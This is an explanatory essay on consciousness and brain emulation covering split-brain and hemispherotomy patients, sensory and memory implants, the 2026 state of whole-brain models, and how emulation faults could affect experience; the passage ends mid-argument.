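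Theories of consciousness also disagree about how many subjects a split-brain patient has. De Haan and colleagues think that global workspace theory and integrated information theory both imply two, because each hemisphere has its own frontal areas and is far more connected internally than to the other. Lamme's theory allows a single subject whose experiences are poorly integrated. Some philosophers have suggested intermediate answers, such as one and a half subjects, or two subjects who share some experiences.

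De Haan and colleagues propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options. Each hemisphere would show its choice by imagining something a brain scanner can identify. Two independent choosers with no preferences would agree a quarter of the time, with about a one in a million chance of agreeing ten times in a row. Frequent agreement would still be hard to interpret, since the hemispheres share a past and might like the same things, but frequent disagreement would be better evidence for two subjects.

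Researchers disagree about whether a split-brain patient is one conscious subject or two. If there are two, weak connections between the halves of an emulation could create a second subject that the half controlling speech knew nothing about. The dispute also affects Masataka Watanabe's proposal to test a machine for consciousness by joining an artificial hemisphere to a living one.

### The hemisphere left in the skull

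After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere is alive but has almost no contact with the rest of the brain or the body. In one common version of the operation, surgeons remove the temporal lobe, sever the corpus callosum, and cut the fibres that connect the remaining cortex to the thalamus, brainstem and other structures below it. A few connections may survive, and in some patients the hemisphere still receives signals about smells. The patient relies on the other hemisphere and cannot report what happens in the isolated one.

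In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask whether a hemisphere surgically disconnected from the rest of the brain might still have experience. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement. They also consider laboratory-grown neural tissue and brains outside the body. Researchers have restored some cellular functions in pig brains up to four hours after death but found no organised activity across the brain. However, the solution they used contained a drug that suppresses such activity.

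People can be conscious while mostly cut off from their surroundings, as they are when dreaming. Patients under the anaesthetic ketamine may have vivid and frightening experiences while surgeons operate on them. In severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, patients may lose all movement and much sensation and seem brain-dead, but some have later recalled being vividly conscious at the time.

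These people still had working connections between the cortex and the structures beneath it. Bayne and colleagues describe two roles those structures might play. The structures might only switch the cortex on, in which case an electrical or chemical stimulus could do this instead. Or their activity might itself be part of the physical basis of experience. In that case an isolated hemisphere could not be conscious, though a whole brain outside the body could be.

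### Blackmon's argument

Blackmon argues that each hemisphere is conscious separately even before surgery. The argument assumes that what a thing experiences depends only on its own internal physical properties, so that two physically identical things must have identical experiences. It then runs roughly as follows:

1. There is something it is like to lose a hemisphere.
2. Losing it involves first experiencing interaction with it and later experiencing the lack of that interaction.
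3. The experience of interacting with it depends only on the part of the brain that will survive, since the hemisphere that is about to go cannot be what loses it.
4. So the surviving hemisphere, or some part of it, already had experience before the operation.

Surgeons could have removed either hemisphere, so the same reasoning applies to both. It also applies to smaller losses, such as a minor stroke or the death of a single cell. Blackmon accepts that a normal brain therefore contains a vast number of overlapping minds, perhaps billions.

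The third step is the doubtful one. One could object that before surgery the whole brain has the experience, and that half of it becomes a subject only once it is on its own. Integrated information theory implies something like this, because it holds that only one of several overlapping systems can be conscious. Blackmon raises a related problem for the view that a connected hemisphere cannot be a person. In a Wada test, one person would have to disappear and another appear each time a hemisphere fell asleep or woke up. This is an odd result, but it may be no odder than the existence of billions of minds.

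Even if Blackmon is right about the intact brain, it doesn't follow that the disconnected hemisphere stays conscious. That hemisphere is diseased, and it loses the brainstem and thalamus, which the surviving hemisphere keeps. Blackmon doesn't object to the surgery, which plainly helps patients, but warns that it may put a conscious being in permanent solitary confinement. In the partial brains Mallah imagines, devices supply the signals from the missing parts, so these brains would at least have something like normal input.

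### Recordings from the isolated hemisphere

The first brain scans left open whether an isolated hemisphere is conscious. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) studied two children with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the isolated hemisphere resembled that of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness.

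Bauer and colleagues scanned 26 patients but could analyse only eight isolated hemispheres, because disease had damaged the relevant areas in the rest. They studied the default-mode network, a group of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. In the isolated hemispheres, activity in parts of this network still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people. Activity in the network usually falls when activity in some other regions rises, but this opposition was weaker. Bauer and colleagues regard activity in the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Other research casts doubt on using that claim to judge these patients, since the network can persist under general anaesthesia and can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences.

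Electrical recordings provide clearer evidence. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) uses scalp recordings from ten children, aged 2 to 11 at the first recording. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of the brain in the other three. Doctors recorded each child awake within a year before surgery and again 7 to 35 months after it. The researchers analysed at least three minutes without epileptic activity from each recording.

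They measured the strength of slow waves, between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, and a quantity called the spectral exponent. The power $P$ of brain activity usually falls as its frequency $f$ rises, roughly according to

$$P(f) \propto f^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the spectral exponent and is negative. If $\beta$ is $-2$, for example, activity at 10 cycles per second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second. If $\beta$ is $-3$, it has a thousandth. The exponent tends to become more negative when people fall into deep sleep or go under an anaesthetic that removes consciousness. It stays closer to its waking value in people who dream under ketamine.

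After surgery, slow waves grew stronger and the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children who were awake or asleep. Activity on the connected side of the patients' brains resembled wakefulness. The disconnected side had exponents between those of the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep, although the children were awake and some were watching cartoons.

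The isolated cortex had smaller and longer slow waves than a normal sleeping brain, and it lacked spindles, brief bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Colombo and colleagues think this makes experience less likely, because people woken from sleep with plenty of slow activity and few spindles tend to report that they were not dreaming. Slow waves also reflect moments when cortical neurons fall silent together, which interrupts the back-and-forth signalling that experience requires according to several theories.

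Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, and they are right to be cautious. In a large survey they cite, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience about 70 percent of the time, but many did report some. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Activity in the diseased cortex was also slightly slow before surgery. The sample was small and included only children whose operations had worked well against their seizures. The nineteen scalp electrodes could easily have missed a small region that was more awake than the rest.

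A more direct method would be to stimulate the isolated cortex and measure how complex its response is, though this could provoke seizures. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020), in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, question whether such measures can show awareness in isolated tissue. Researchers have validated them on people who could report their experience at the time or afterwards, which an isolated hemisphere can never do.

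The recordings offer some reassurance about emulating a cortex without a brainstem or thalamus. If the model behaves like real isolated cortex, it may settle into slow waves and experience little or nothing. But a model in that state would be of limited use, and its developers would want to wake it up. Bayne and colleagues suggest that artificial stimulation might restore some form of consciousness to isolated cortex. Developers who gave their model realistic signals in place of the missing structures would therefore remove the main reason to think it experienced little or nothing.

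## Patients with implants that replace or drive neural tissue

People with artificial parts in their nervous systems can describe their experience, unlike a disconnected hemisphere. Their implants are the only existing cases in which electronics feed human experience directly. None of these devices copies living tissue closely enough to make its user a functional isomorph of anyone, but early replacement parts for the brain would probably be crude too.

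Some implants supply input by turning sound or light into electrical pulses, which living tissue then processes. Others stimulate existing tissue to change how it works. Engineers have also designed a few experimental devices to stand in for a stage of the brain's own processing. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains that such a device receives signals from one brain region and sends a re-encoded version to another, whereas a sensory implant takes its input from the outside world.

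| Device | Source of its signals | What it stimulates | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Microphone | Auditory nerve | Supplies input |
| Retinal implant | Camera | Surviving cells in the retina | Supplies input |
| Cortical visual implant | Camera | Visual cortex | Supplies input |
| Deep brain stimulator | Usually a preset pattern | Structures deep in the brain | Modulates tissue |
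| Hippocampal prosthesis | Neurons in the hippocampus | Other neurons in the hippocampus | Stands in for processing |

### Cochlear implants and the normal ear

A cochlear implant's processor splits sound into frequency bands, and 12 to 24 electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the auditory nerve according to the sound in each band. Almost everyone considering an implant asks what it will sound like. *Ten years of research on the sound quality of cochlear implants* (Dorman, Natale and Stohl, 2026) reviews more than a decade of attempts to find out.

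In one study, 255 users at a clinic in Hanover chose adjectives to describe the sound of their implants. Thinking back to the time just after activation, they often picked "computer-like", "metallic" or "Mickey Mouse-like", and only about 20 percent picked "clear". After several years of use, 66 percent picked "clear". Nobody can check these descriptions, so the sound may have become clearer, or the users may have stopped noticing what was wrong with it.

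People with a cochlear implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other can provide better evidence. Researchers play clean speech to the implant and an altered version to the normal ear, adjusting the altered version until the patient says the two sound alike. The patient then rates the match out of ten. Other people can listen to the matched version and find out which alterations were needed to produce it.

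Ten of the 30 patients in one group rated their match at 9.5 or higher. Many of the matches sounded muffled, and an early patient said the implant was like hearing someone talk from behind a door. To check how close a match rated 9.5 was, the researchers played an altered recording in one ear of people with two normal ears and had them match it in the other. Most of the highly rated matches sounded close to the original.

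One patient with about three years' experience of the implant called its sound clear, lush, rich and normal. Yet the sound that the patient rated 9.8 as a match was far from normal speech. To produce it, the researchers had to raise the voice by 80 hertz, flatten most of its intonation, blur it heavily, remove the low frequencies and make it metallic.

Dorman and colleagues suggest that the distortions were still present in the patient's brain but no longer stood out, as happens with a familiar voice. If so, the questionnaire and the match are both accurate, because they draw on different levels of processing. The match shows how the implant sounded when the patient listened closely, but the implant may have sounded less strange in ordinary conversation.

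This patient is a little like Joe, the half-silicon man in Chalmers's thought experiment, who sincerely describes an altered experience as normal. But a comparison with the other ear revealed the difference at once. This was possible only because the implant sends the brain different signals than a healthy ear does, whereas Joe's chips send the same signals as the tissue they replaced.

Studies of this kind have also shown how hard it is to predict experience from engineering. Clinics used to demonstrate the sound of an implant with a vocoder, a program that splits speech into bands much as the implant's processor does. When patients with one normal ear compared one common type of vocoder with their implant, they gave it a median similarity of only 2.9 out of 10. An emulation's experience will probably be even harder to predict from its code.

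Some cochlear implant users seem to hear almost normally. In *Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound to approximate the perceptual experience*, Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne (2025) altered speech to match what 15 people heard through implants they had used for at least two years. The final matches averaged 9.7 out of 10. Two people needed no alteration, and the four with more than six years' experience needed little or none.

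This suggests that the sound becomes more natural with time, but Kopsch and colleagues did not follow anyone from year to year. One of the two participants who needed no alteration had recently been using the implant for about six minutes a day. Some participants also had age-related hearing loss in the "normal" ear, which would make muffled sound from the implant seem less unusual. When Dorman's group tested six users of a shorter implant at about eight months and again at about three years, five still needed the voice's resonances shifted upwards.

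Even a perfect match may leave something out. Several of Kopsch's participants said that hearing with the implant felt different and took more concentration, although they couldn't explain why. Dorman's group tested a professional sound engineer who needed a constant low drone in the background to get a perfect match. Patients without that training might hear such a drone and not know how to ask for it.

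People who are deaf in both ears may hear something different through an implant than people with one hearing ear do, because they have no normal sound to compare with. A patient whose whole visual cortex was artificial would likewise be able to compare their vision only with memories of how things looked, and those memories might depend on the tissue that was replaced.

### What users of visual implants see

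Most retinal implants so far have produced a much stranger experience. Erickson-Davis and Korzybska (2021), in *What do blind people “see” with retinal prostheses?*, interviewed and observed 16 people who had lost their sight and received an Argus II or IRIS II implant. These devices have 60 and 150 electrodes, respectively, on the inner surface of the retina. The designers hoped each electrode would produce one small dot of light, called a phosphene, so that the dots could form pictures like the bulbs on a scoreboard.

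Users often saw something else. One compared the flashes to "exploding, pink popcorn", and another saw red diamonds, sometimes in a cluster, when only one electrode was active. A man saw half circles inside circles, then a smaller, dimmer shape when the therapists repeated the same pulse. Users called artificial vision fundamentally different from the sight they remembered.

With months of training, the patients learned what the flashes meant. One woman identified a car by piecing together the glints from its bumper, bonnet and windscreen. A man who did well on a test with striped patterns said the stripes didn't look like the lines he remembered. He had learned to call them lines because he knew that was what they were supposed to be. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a patient has regained the experience the test was designed around.

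All the users and therapists said that the flashes did not change over the years. The users became better at interpreting them but always found it tiring. So people can adapt to an altered experience without it becoming any more normal. The interviews may even make the devices sound better than they were, since some users were reluctant to complain for fear of losing a place in the trial of the next model.

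A newer implant called PRIMA gives much sharper vision. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Surgeons placed a chip two millimetres wide, with 378 light-powered pixels, under the damaged part of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and a projector sends it to the chip as near-infrared light. The chip stimulates the cells that used to receive signals from the dead photoreceptors.

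The researchers tested 32 of the participants a year later. Twenty-six of them (81 percent) had gained the equivalent of at least ten letters on an eye chart, and 27 said they could read letters, numbers or words at home. The average gain was about 25 letters, much of it from the glasses' zoom. Nineteen participants had 26 serious adverse events between them, mostly soon after surgery, and most cleared up within two months.

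A questionnaire about how poor sight affected the participants' lives showed no change, though Holz and colleagues say that the trial was too small to detect one and that the questionnaire may not suit people who see so little. The trial had no control group, and the device's maker, Science Corporation, analysed the data. European regulators approved the device in 2026, according to *The EU Just Approved This First-Of-Its-Kind Ocular Implant* (Kenney, 2026). That October, Science Corp. (2026) announced three-year results that it said showed a lasting benefit.

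People with the PRIMA retinal implant have natural vision around the edges and see the artificial image in the centre at the same time. They could therefore compare the two, much as people with one normal ear and a cochlear implant in the other can compare sounds. The trial mainly measured how well they could see, so it provides little evidence about how the artificial image looked to them.

Cortical implants bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a woman, blind for 16 years, who received a 96-electrode implant called CORTIVIS. Eighty-eight of the electrodes produced phosphenes (perceived spots of light), and she learned to recognise some letters before surgeons removed the implant at six months, as planned. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*,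 built a model of the visual cortex that predicts the size, brightness and shape of what such patients see. They expect the organisation of the cortex to limit the quality of this vision for the foreseeable future.

Stimulation might also affect the rest of the visual system. *The unexpected sight* reports on a man who had been completely blind for more than three years. After researchers began stimulating his visual cortex, he regained enough natural sight to read large print. One case can't show that the stimulation was responsible. But if it was, researchers who replace part of a brain can't assume that the rest will work as before.

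### When a maker withdraws support

Many people with visual implants rarely use them. In *Aligning Visual Prosthetic Development With Implantee Needs*, Nadolskis, Turkstra and colleagues (2024) asked four Argus II users and two users of a cortical implant called Orion how often they used the device for each of 12 everyday activities. The answer was "never" in 57 of 72 cases. When six researchers who had worked with these implants were asked what answers they expected, they said "never" only 29 times. One user turned off the stimulation while crossing a street because there were too many flashing lights.

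For some people, though, losing the device was a serious blow. Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company* reports that Second Sight, the maker of Argus II, began phasing out the device in 2019 and then ran into severe financial trouble. Strickland and Harris (2022) spent a year investigating how this affected users, which they describe in *How an investigation gave voice to people*. Upgrades stopped, and people whose devices broke could not get replacements.

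Barbara Campbell had used her implant for four years when it failed as she was changing trains in the New York subway. According to Science Friday, she heard a few beeps, and then the patches of light and dark disappeared. Another user told Erickson-Davis and Korzybska that having an implant fail was like going blind all over again. When one man's implant stopped working, he was told that the problem was in his eye, but nobody showed him any evidence.

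Campbell noticed the loss immediately because her implant only supplied input, and the parts of her brain that could register the missing input were intact. If a device that had taken over part of the cortex failed, the patient might be as unaware of the loss as people with Anton's syndrome are of their blindness. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks what makers owe to people who depend on their devices. The same question applies to anyone who creates an emulation and has to keep it running.

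### Deep brain stimulation and the self

Deep brain stimulation affects mood and motivation as well as movement. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a stimulator sends pulses through them, most often to relieve the tremor, slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020) notes in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that some patients have developed hypersexuality and others have reported more apathy. When doctors use the treatment experimentally for psychiatric disorders, changing the patient's emotions may be the whole purpose.

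Ethicists have asked whether such changes alter a patient's personality, sense of self or agency (control over their actions). The answer depends partly on definitions. *Becoming more oneself?*, which concerns patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, discusses a proposal by Matthis Synofzik and Thomas Schlaepfer to count basic sensory and motor states as part of personality. On that view, stopping a tremor changes someone's personality. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* defines personality more narrowly, as a persistent pattern of inner experience and behaviour.

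The evidence is also thin. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* surveyed 77 works from ten years of writing on the subject. Sixty-five were reviews, commentaries and similar pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two were original articles with quantitative data. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, say the lack of randomised trials is a general weakness of the research.

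Gilbert and colleagues have argued that ethicists were theorising about a phenomenon nobody had properly established. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that claims should fit the evidence, but doubt that the trials Gilbert's group wants could show whether stimulation changes personality directly. A patient might change because of the current, or because a long illness has suddenly eased, changing their marriage and daily routine. A randomised trial could show that treated patients changed more than untreated ones without showing why. Opposite changes could also cancel out in the averages, if some patients became more impulsive and others more apathetic.

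Doctors can switch the stimulator off and ask the patient to compare, which helps detect effects that come and go quickly but not those that build up over months. Stimulation may also affect the patient's judgement. Someone it has made apathetic may not be bothered by the apathy, and a relative might be the first to complain. A cochlear implant, by contrast, alters the sound but largely spares the parts of the brain used to judge whether it sounds odd.

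Besides distorting colours or sounds, a faulty artificial part could therefore change how much a patient minded the result, if it interfered with the circuits behind mood and motivation. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens in people, even though patients can talk and their families knew them before surgery. They would have much less evidence for an emulated mouse.

### The hippocampal prosthesis

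The best-developed attempt to substitute for a stage of neural processing is a prosthesis for the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new long-term memories. Signals in the hippocampus pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The prosthesis records neurons in CA3, predicts how neurons in CA1 should respond, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* notes that ordinary deep brain stimulation, by contrast, typically delivers a stereotyped pattern that does not carry a neural code.

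*Memory Prosthesis* describes the model behind the predictions. In simplified form, each output neuron has a potential

$$w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where $u$ is the effect of incoming spikes, $a$ is the after-effect of the neuron's own earlier spikes, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The model neuron fires whenever $w$ reaches a threshold. Researchers fit the model to recordings, so it captures how CA1 tends to respond to CA3 without reproducing the chemistry in between.

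They first tested the device in rats after chemically damaging the connection between CA3 and CA1. In a memory task, the rats had to choose the option they had not seen before. They chose correctly less than half the time without the prosthesis and more than 90 percent of the time with it.

In people, the effects have been smaller and less consistent. In the first human trial, eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury had to remember an image and pick it out after a delay. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that their performance improved by about 35 percent, but that nobody has yet established how widely the result applies.

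A later study, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, used each patient's own recordings to derive fixed stimulation patterns for particular kinds of image. With stimulation, performance changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and image category, improving in roughly 15 percent and declining in roughly 8 percent.

The device has probably not replaced anything in a human brain. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* argues that a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus as well as bypass the damage. In these trials, the electrodes stimulated living neurons in the patients' own hippocampus, which still received its usual signals. The experiments in rats came closer to replacement, but rats cannot report whether remembering feels different. *Advances in neuroprostheses*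 calls current work on memory devices "still largely exploratory".

Even a perfect hippocampal prosthesis would reveal little about whether silicon can support experience. People with severe damage to both hippocampi can't form lasting new memories, but they are plainly conscious and can see, hear and feel pain. A patient with the prosthesis could have a normal conscious life even if the device contributed nothing to experience except better recall.

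### Tissue that no implant has replaced

Theories of consciousness that disagree about an artificial visual cortex can make the same predictions about all these patients. Someone with a retinal implant still has a living visual cortex with its feedback loops, frontal areas that receive its signals, and all the usual chemistry. Lamme's recurrent processing theory, global workspace theory and biological naturalism would therefore all predict that the person sees something, so the implants' success does not favour any of them. The same is true of CORTIVIS, whose electrodes stimulate cortical neurons but do not replace them.

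The implants are better evidence about crude parts that supply the brain's input. Such parts commonly alter experience, and patients can usually say so, at least at first. Many then get used to the change, because the experience becomes more normal, they learn to interpret it, or they stop noticing it. But patients rely on healthy tissue both to report the change and to get used to it. There is much less reason to expect the same from someone whose artificial parts have replaced the tissue that produces an experience, or the tissue needed to notice a change in it.

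## Faults in brain models and what they could do to experience

A brain model has to replace the whole brain, while an implant replaces or drives only a small amount of living tissue, so the model's makers have far more opportunities to leave something out or get it wrong. No model comes close to reproducing a human brain in detail, but models of small animals' brains already have many of the faults that an early human emulation might have.

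### Brain models at the end of 2026

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed work on five species. The table gives their figures, with a newer neuron count for the fly from *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Largest recordings of single neurons | Wiring diagram | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half, 1.7 times a second | Complete, for several worms | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
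| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | 70 to 80 percent, once a second | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Some eye movements, holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 166,700, including the nerve cord | Upper third of the brain, about 10 times a second | Complete | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Up to 1 million, twice a second | A cubic millimetre of cortex | Responses of visual cortex to moving patterns |
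| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | A cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread | Coarse signals from brain scans |

Most of the animal recordings track calcium, which changes too slowly to show every spike, and researchers usually have to hold the animal's head still.

Wiring diagrams have become much cheaper. Each neuron in the original worm diagram cost about $16,500 to reconstruct, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

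The best whole-brain model so far is of a fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues built it from a wiring diagram with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The team tuned only one number, which scales the strength of every synapse. They used the model to predict how feeding and grooming circuits would respond in real flies, and 91 percent of their 164 predictions were right.

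Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain but don't copy any particular person's brain. A team led by Lu simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, using brain scans to estimate how strongly different regions connect. The model's activity correlated with participants' emotional ratings of pictures. The simulation ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle reported that scientists expected full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish larva in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a wiring diagram of the mouse brain alone.

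### The embodied fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a virtual fly that walked and groomed itself, apparently controlled by a simulated brain. Some people called it an upload, but Eon described it as "very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Eon combined three published pieces: a fly brain's wiring diagram, a model of part of the visual system, and a virtual body called NeuroMechFly.

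The virtual body, NeuroMechFly, had already learned to walk with a simpler controller, so its walking reveals little about the brain model attached to it. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model also seemed to lack a nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's Andregg concedes that the company couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Eon instead took patterns of brain activity that go with particular movements and linked them to the virtual body. The virtual fly can flap its wings but can't fly.

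According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly can't form memories either, because its connections never change with experience. Nexithon also says the fly's behaviour is 91 percent accurate, but this figure appears to come from Shiu's tests of the brain model without a body. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that a proper test would check whether the model's neurons reproduce known patterns of activity.

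In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a brain model's behaviour can be misleading. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked much like a real one. If a trained network can compensate for a brain from the wrong species, it could presumably also compensate for a damaged brain, and hide the damage from anyone who looked only at behaviour.

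Hobbyists have since used a map of the male fly's entire brain and nerve cord to play video games and control robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains that most of the demonstrations whose code is available don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a more complete version, which gets feedback from a small walking machine and runs faster than real time on a home computer.

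### From technical fault to mental effect

Many faults result from deliberate compromises. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that a more detailed model needs more data, storage and computing time. For example, modellers can divide a neuron into thousands of compartments and calculate the voltage in each. Merging compartments saves computation but gradually increases the error, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. Developers make dozens of choices like this, so an early emulation would probably be simplified in many places.

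**Missed synapses.** Software that traces neurons misses some synapses, and proofreaders found signs of this in the map of a fly larva's brain. Linssen and Koene think these errors could erase or distort memories, since the pattern of synapses probably stores them. The result would look like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury.

The harm would depend on which synapses the software missed. Suppose a memory uses 100 synapses and the software misses 1 percent of all synapses at random. The memory has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one synapse, but it will almost certainly survive if any 90 of the 100 are enough to preserve it. If the software instead tends to miss very small synapses, a memory stored mostly in those could disappear.

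Missing connections can damage a brain model. When researchers deleted connections from a detailed model of a worm, activity changed throughout the network and the simulated worm crawled less well. But no model contains a person's memories, so the idea that missing connections would cause amnesia is conjecture. Healthy worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, which suggests that a nervous system can work with different wiring, though different wiring might not preserve the same memories.

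**Long time steps.** A simulation advances in small jumps, and if these are too long, spikes that should arrive at different times may arrive together. Suppose a model neuron fires when its voltage reaches 1, each incoming spike adds 0.51, and the voltage decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. If two spikes arrive 0.8 milliseconds apart, the voltage peaks at

$$0.51\,(1 + e^{-0.8/10}) \approx 0.98,$$

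and the neuron stays silent. A simulation with steps of 1 millisecond may put both spikes in the same step. The voltage then reaches 1.02 and the neuron fires, at exactly the same moment as every other neuron that crosses its threshold during that step. The network can therefore become more synchronised than the brain it copies.

The simulation in *Fly Rig Anatomy* uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which would keep those two spikes apart. But halving the step typically doubles the computation, so developers of a much larger emulation would be tempted to use longer steps.

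In people, excessive synchrony accompanies epileptic seizures. Many seizures interrupt consciousness, and milder ones can cause strange sensations. An emulation with artificial synchrony might have similar episodes. The artificial synchrony follows from simple arithmetic, but nobody has shown that it would affect experience in this way.

Rounding could leave an emulation with its old memories but unable to form new ones. Linssen and Koene note that some models store each number with only 8 bits, which allows 256 values. If these values represent the strength of a synapse, the smallest possible change is about 0.4 percent of the maximum. A learning event that should strengthen the synapse by 0.1 percent would then have no effect, however often it was repeated. Developers could avoid this by rounding up or down at random, so that small changes are preserved on average.

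**Missing neuromodulators.** Shiu's model treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as if they simply excited their neighbours, and no worm simulation includes any of the worm's more than 300 neuropeptides. Such omissions matter even in a worm, because when researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured signalling between thousands of pairs, signals often took routes not expected from the wiring diagram, partly because chemicals had spread outside the synapses.

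Drugs that act on neuromodulators can quickly change a person's mood and alertness, and smaller differences matter too. Linssen and Koene describe a common genetic variant that affects how quickly the front of the brain breaks down dopamine. Researchers have linked this variant to better working memory.

The effect of leaving a neuromodulator out of an emulation is harder to predict. Developers fit the rest of the model to recordings from brains that contained the chemical, so the emulation might be stuck in whatever state those brains were in, rather than showing the effects of a shortage. Many recordings come from restrained animals, which may be stressed, so a mouse emulation fitted to them could perhaps be permanently tense. This is speculation, but it suggests that developers should record animals in several states, including calm ones.

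**Missing body and senses.** In the OpenWorm simulation, signals have passed from the neurons to the body but not back. A human emulation might similarly lack touch, balance, or signals from the heart and lungs. An emulation without eyes might hallucinate, as some blind people do.

Signals from inside the body could be a greater danger. Developers who didn't model the lungs would still have to give the neurons that monitor breathing some input, even if only zero or a constant. The rest of the brain might interpret a badly chosen value as suffocation, and the emulation could do nothing to change it. There is no direct evidence for this in any model. But developers can also leave out some bodily limits on purpose, and Linssen and Koene mention that an emulation might be better off without the limit of a finite oxygen supply.

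**Averaged parameters.** Modellers rarely have enough measurements from one brain, so they use measurements from other brains as well. One model of a zebrafish's eye-movement circuit took its wiring from a single fish, and its makers checked it against recordings from 20 others. The Blue Brain Project filled gaps in its model of young rats' cortex with data from mice and from adult rats.

Averaging parameters from several brains can produce a model that works like none of them. Suppose a circuit works only if the product of two parameters is 4. One animal has the values 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so the averaged circuit fails even though both animals are healthy. A human emulation built this way might have a blander personality than the original person, or unstable moods that none of the donors had.

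Evidence is mixed on whether data from other animals improves a model of an individual's brain. Researchers who trained a network to predict one zebrafish's brain activity got no benefit from first training it on two other fish. But a network with a core trained on eight mice, and then adjusted to each individual, predicted activity better than networks trained on one mouse alone. Using data from other brains may therefore be safe if developers also have enough data to fit the model to the individual.

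| Fault | Effect on the model | Possible mental effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed synapses | Altered connections | Loss of old memories | Models show disrupted activity; amnesia is conjecture |
| Long time steps | Artificial synchrony | Seizures or lapses of consciousness | Arithmetic shows synchrony; patients show effects of seizures; the link between them is conjecture |
| Coarse rounding | No small changes to synapses | Inability to form new memories | Arithmetic shows lost changes; the mental effect is conjecture |
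| Missing neuromodulators | Wrong or fixed responsiveness | Disturbed mood or alertness | Drugs show the link in people; the effect in an emulation is conjecture |
| Missing body and senses | Absent or constant input | Hallucinations, breathlessness | Blind patients show hallucinations; the rest is conjecture |
| Averaged parameters | Poor fit to any individual | Changed personality or mood | Tests on fish and mice conflict; the mental effect is conjecture |

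These faults could also make each other worse. An emulation might cope with missing synapses or coarse rounding alone, but fail if it had both, because it could not relearn what it had lost. Linssen and Koene compare the faults to the hundreds of genetic variants associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect.

### Whether a faithful copy inherits mental disorder

Better engineering might not protect an emulation from distress. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that even a perfect emulation of a healthy brain could become mentally ill:

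1. The brain carries out every mental function.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorder.
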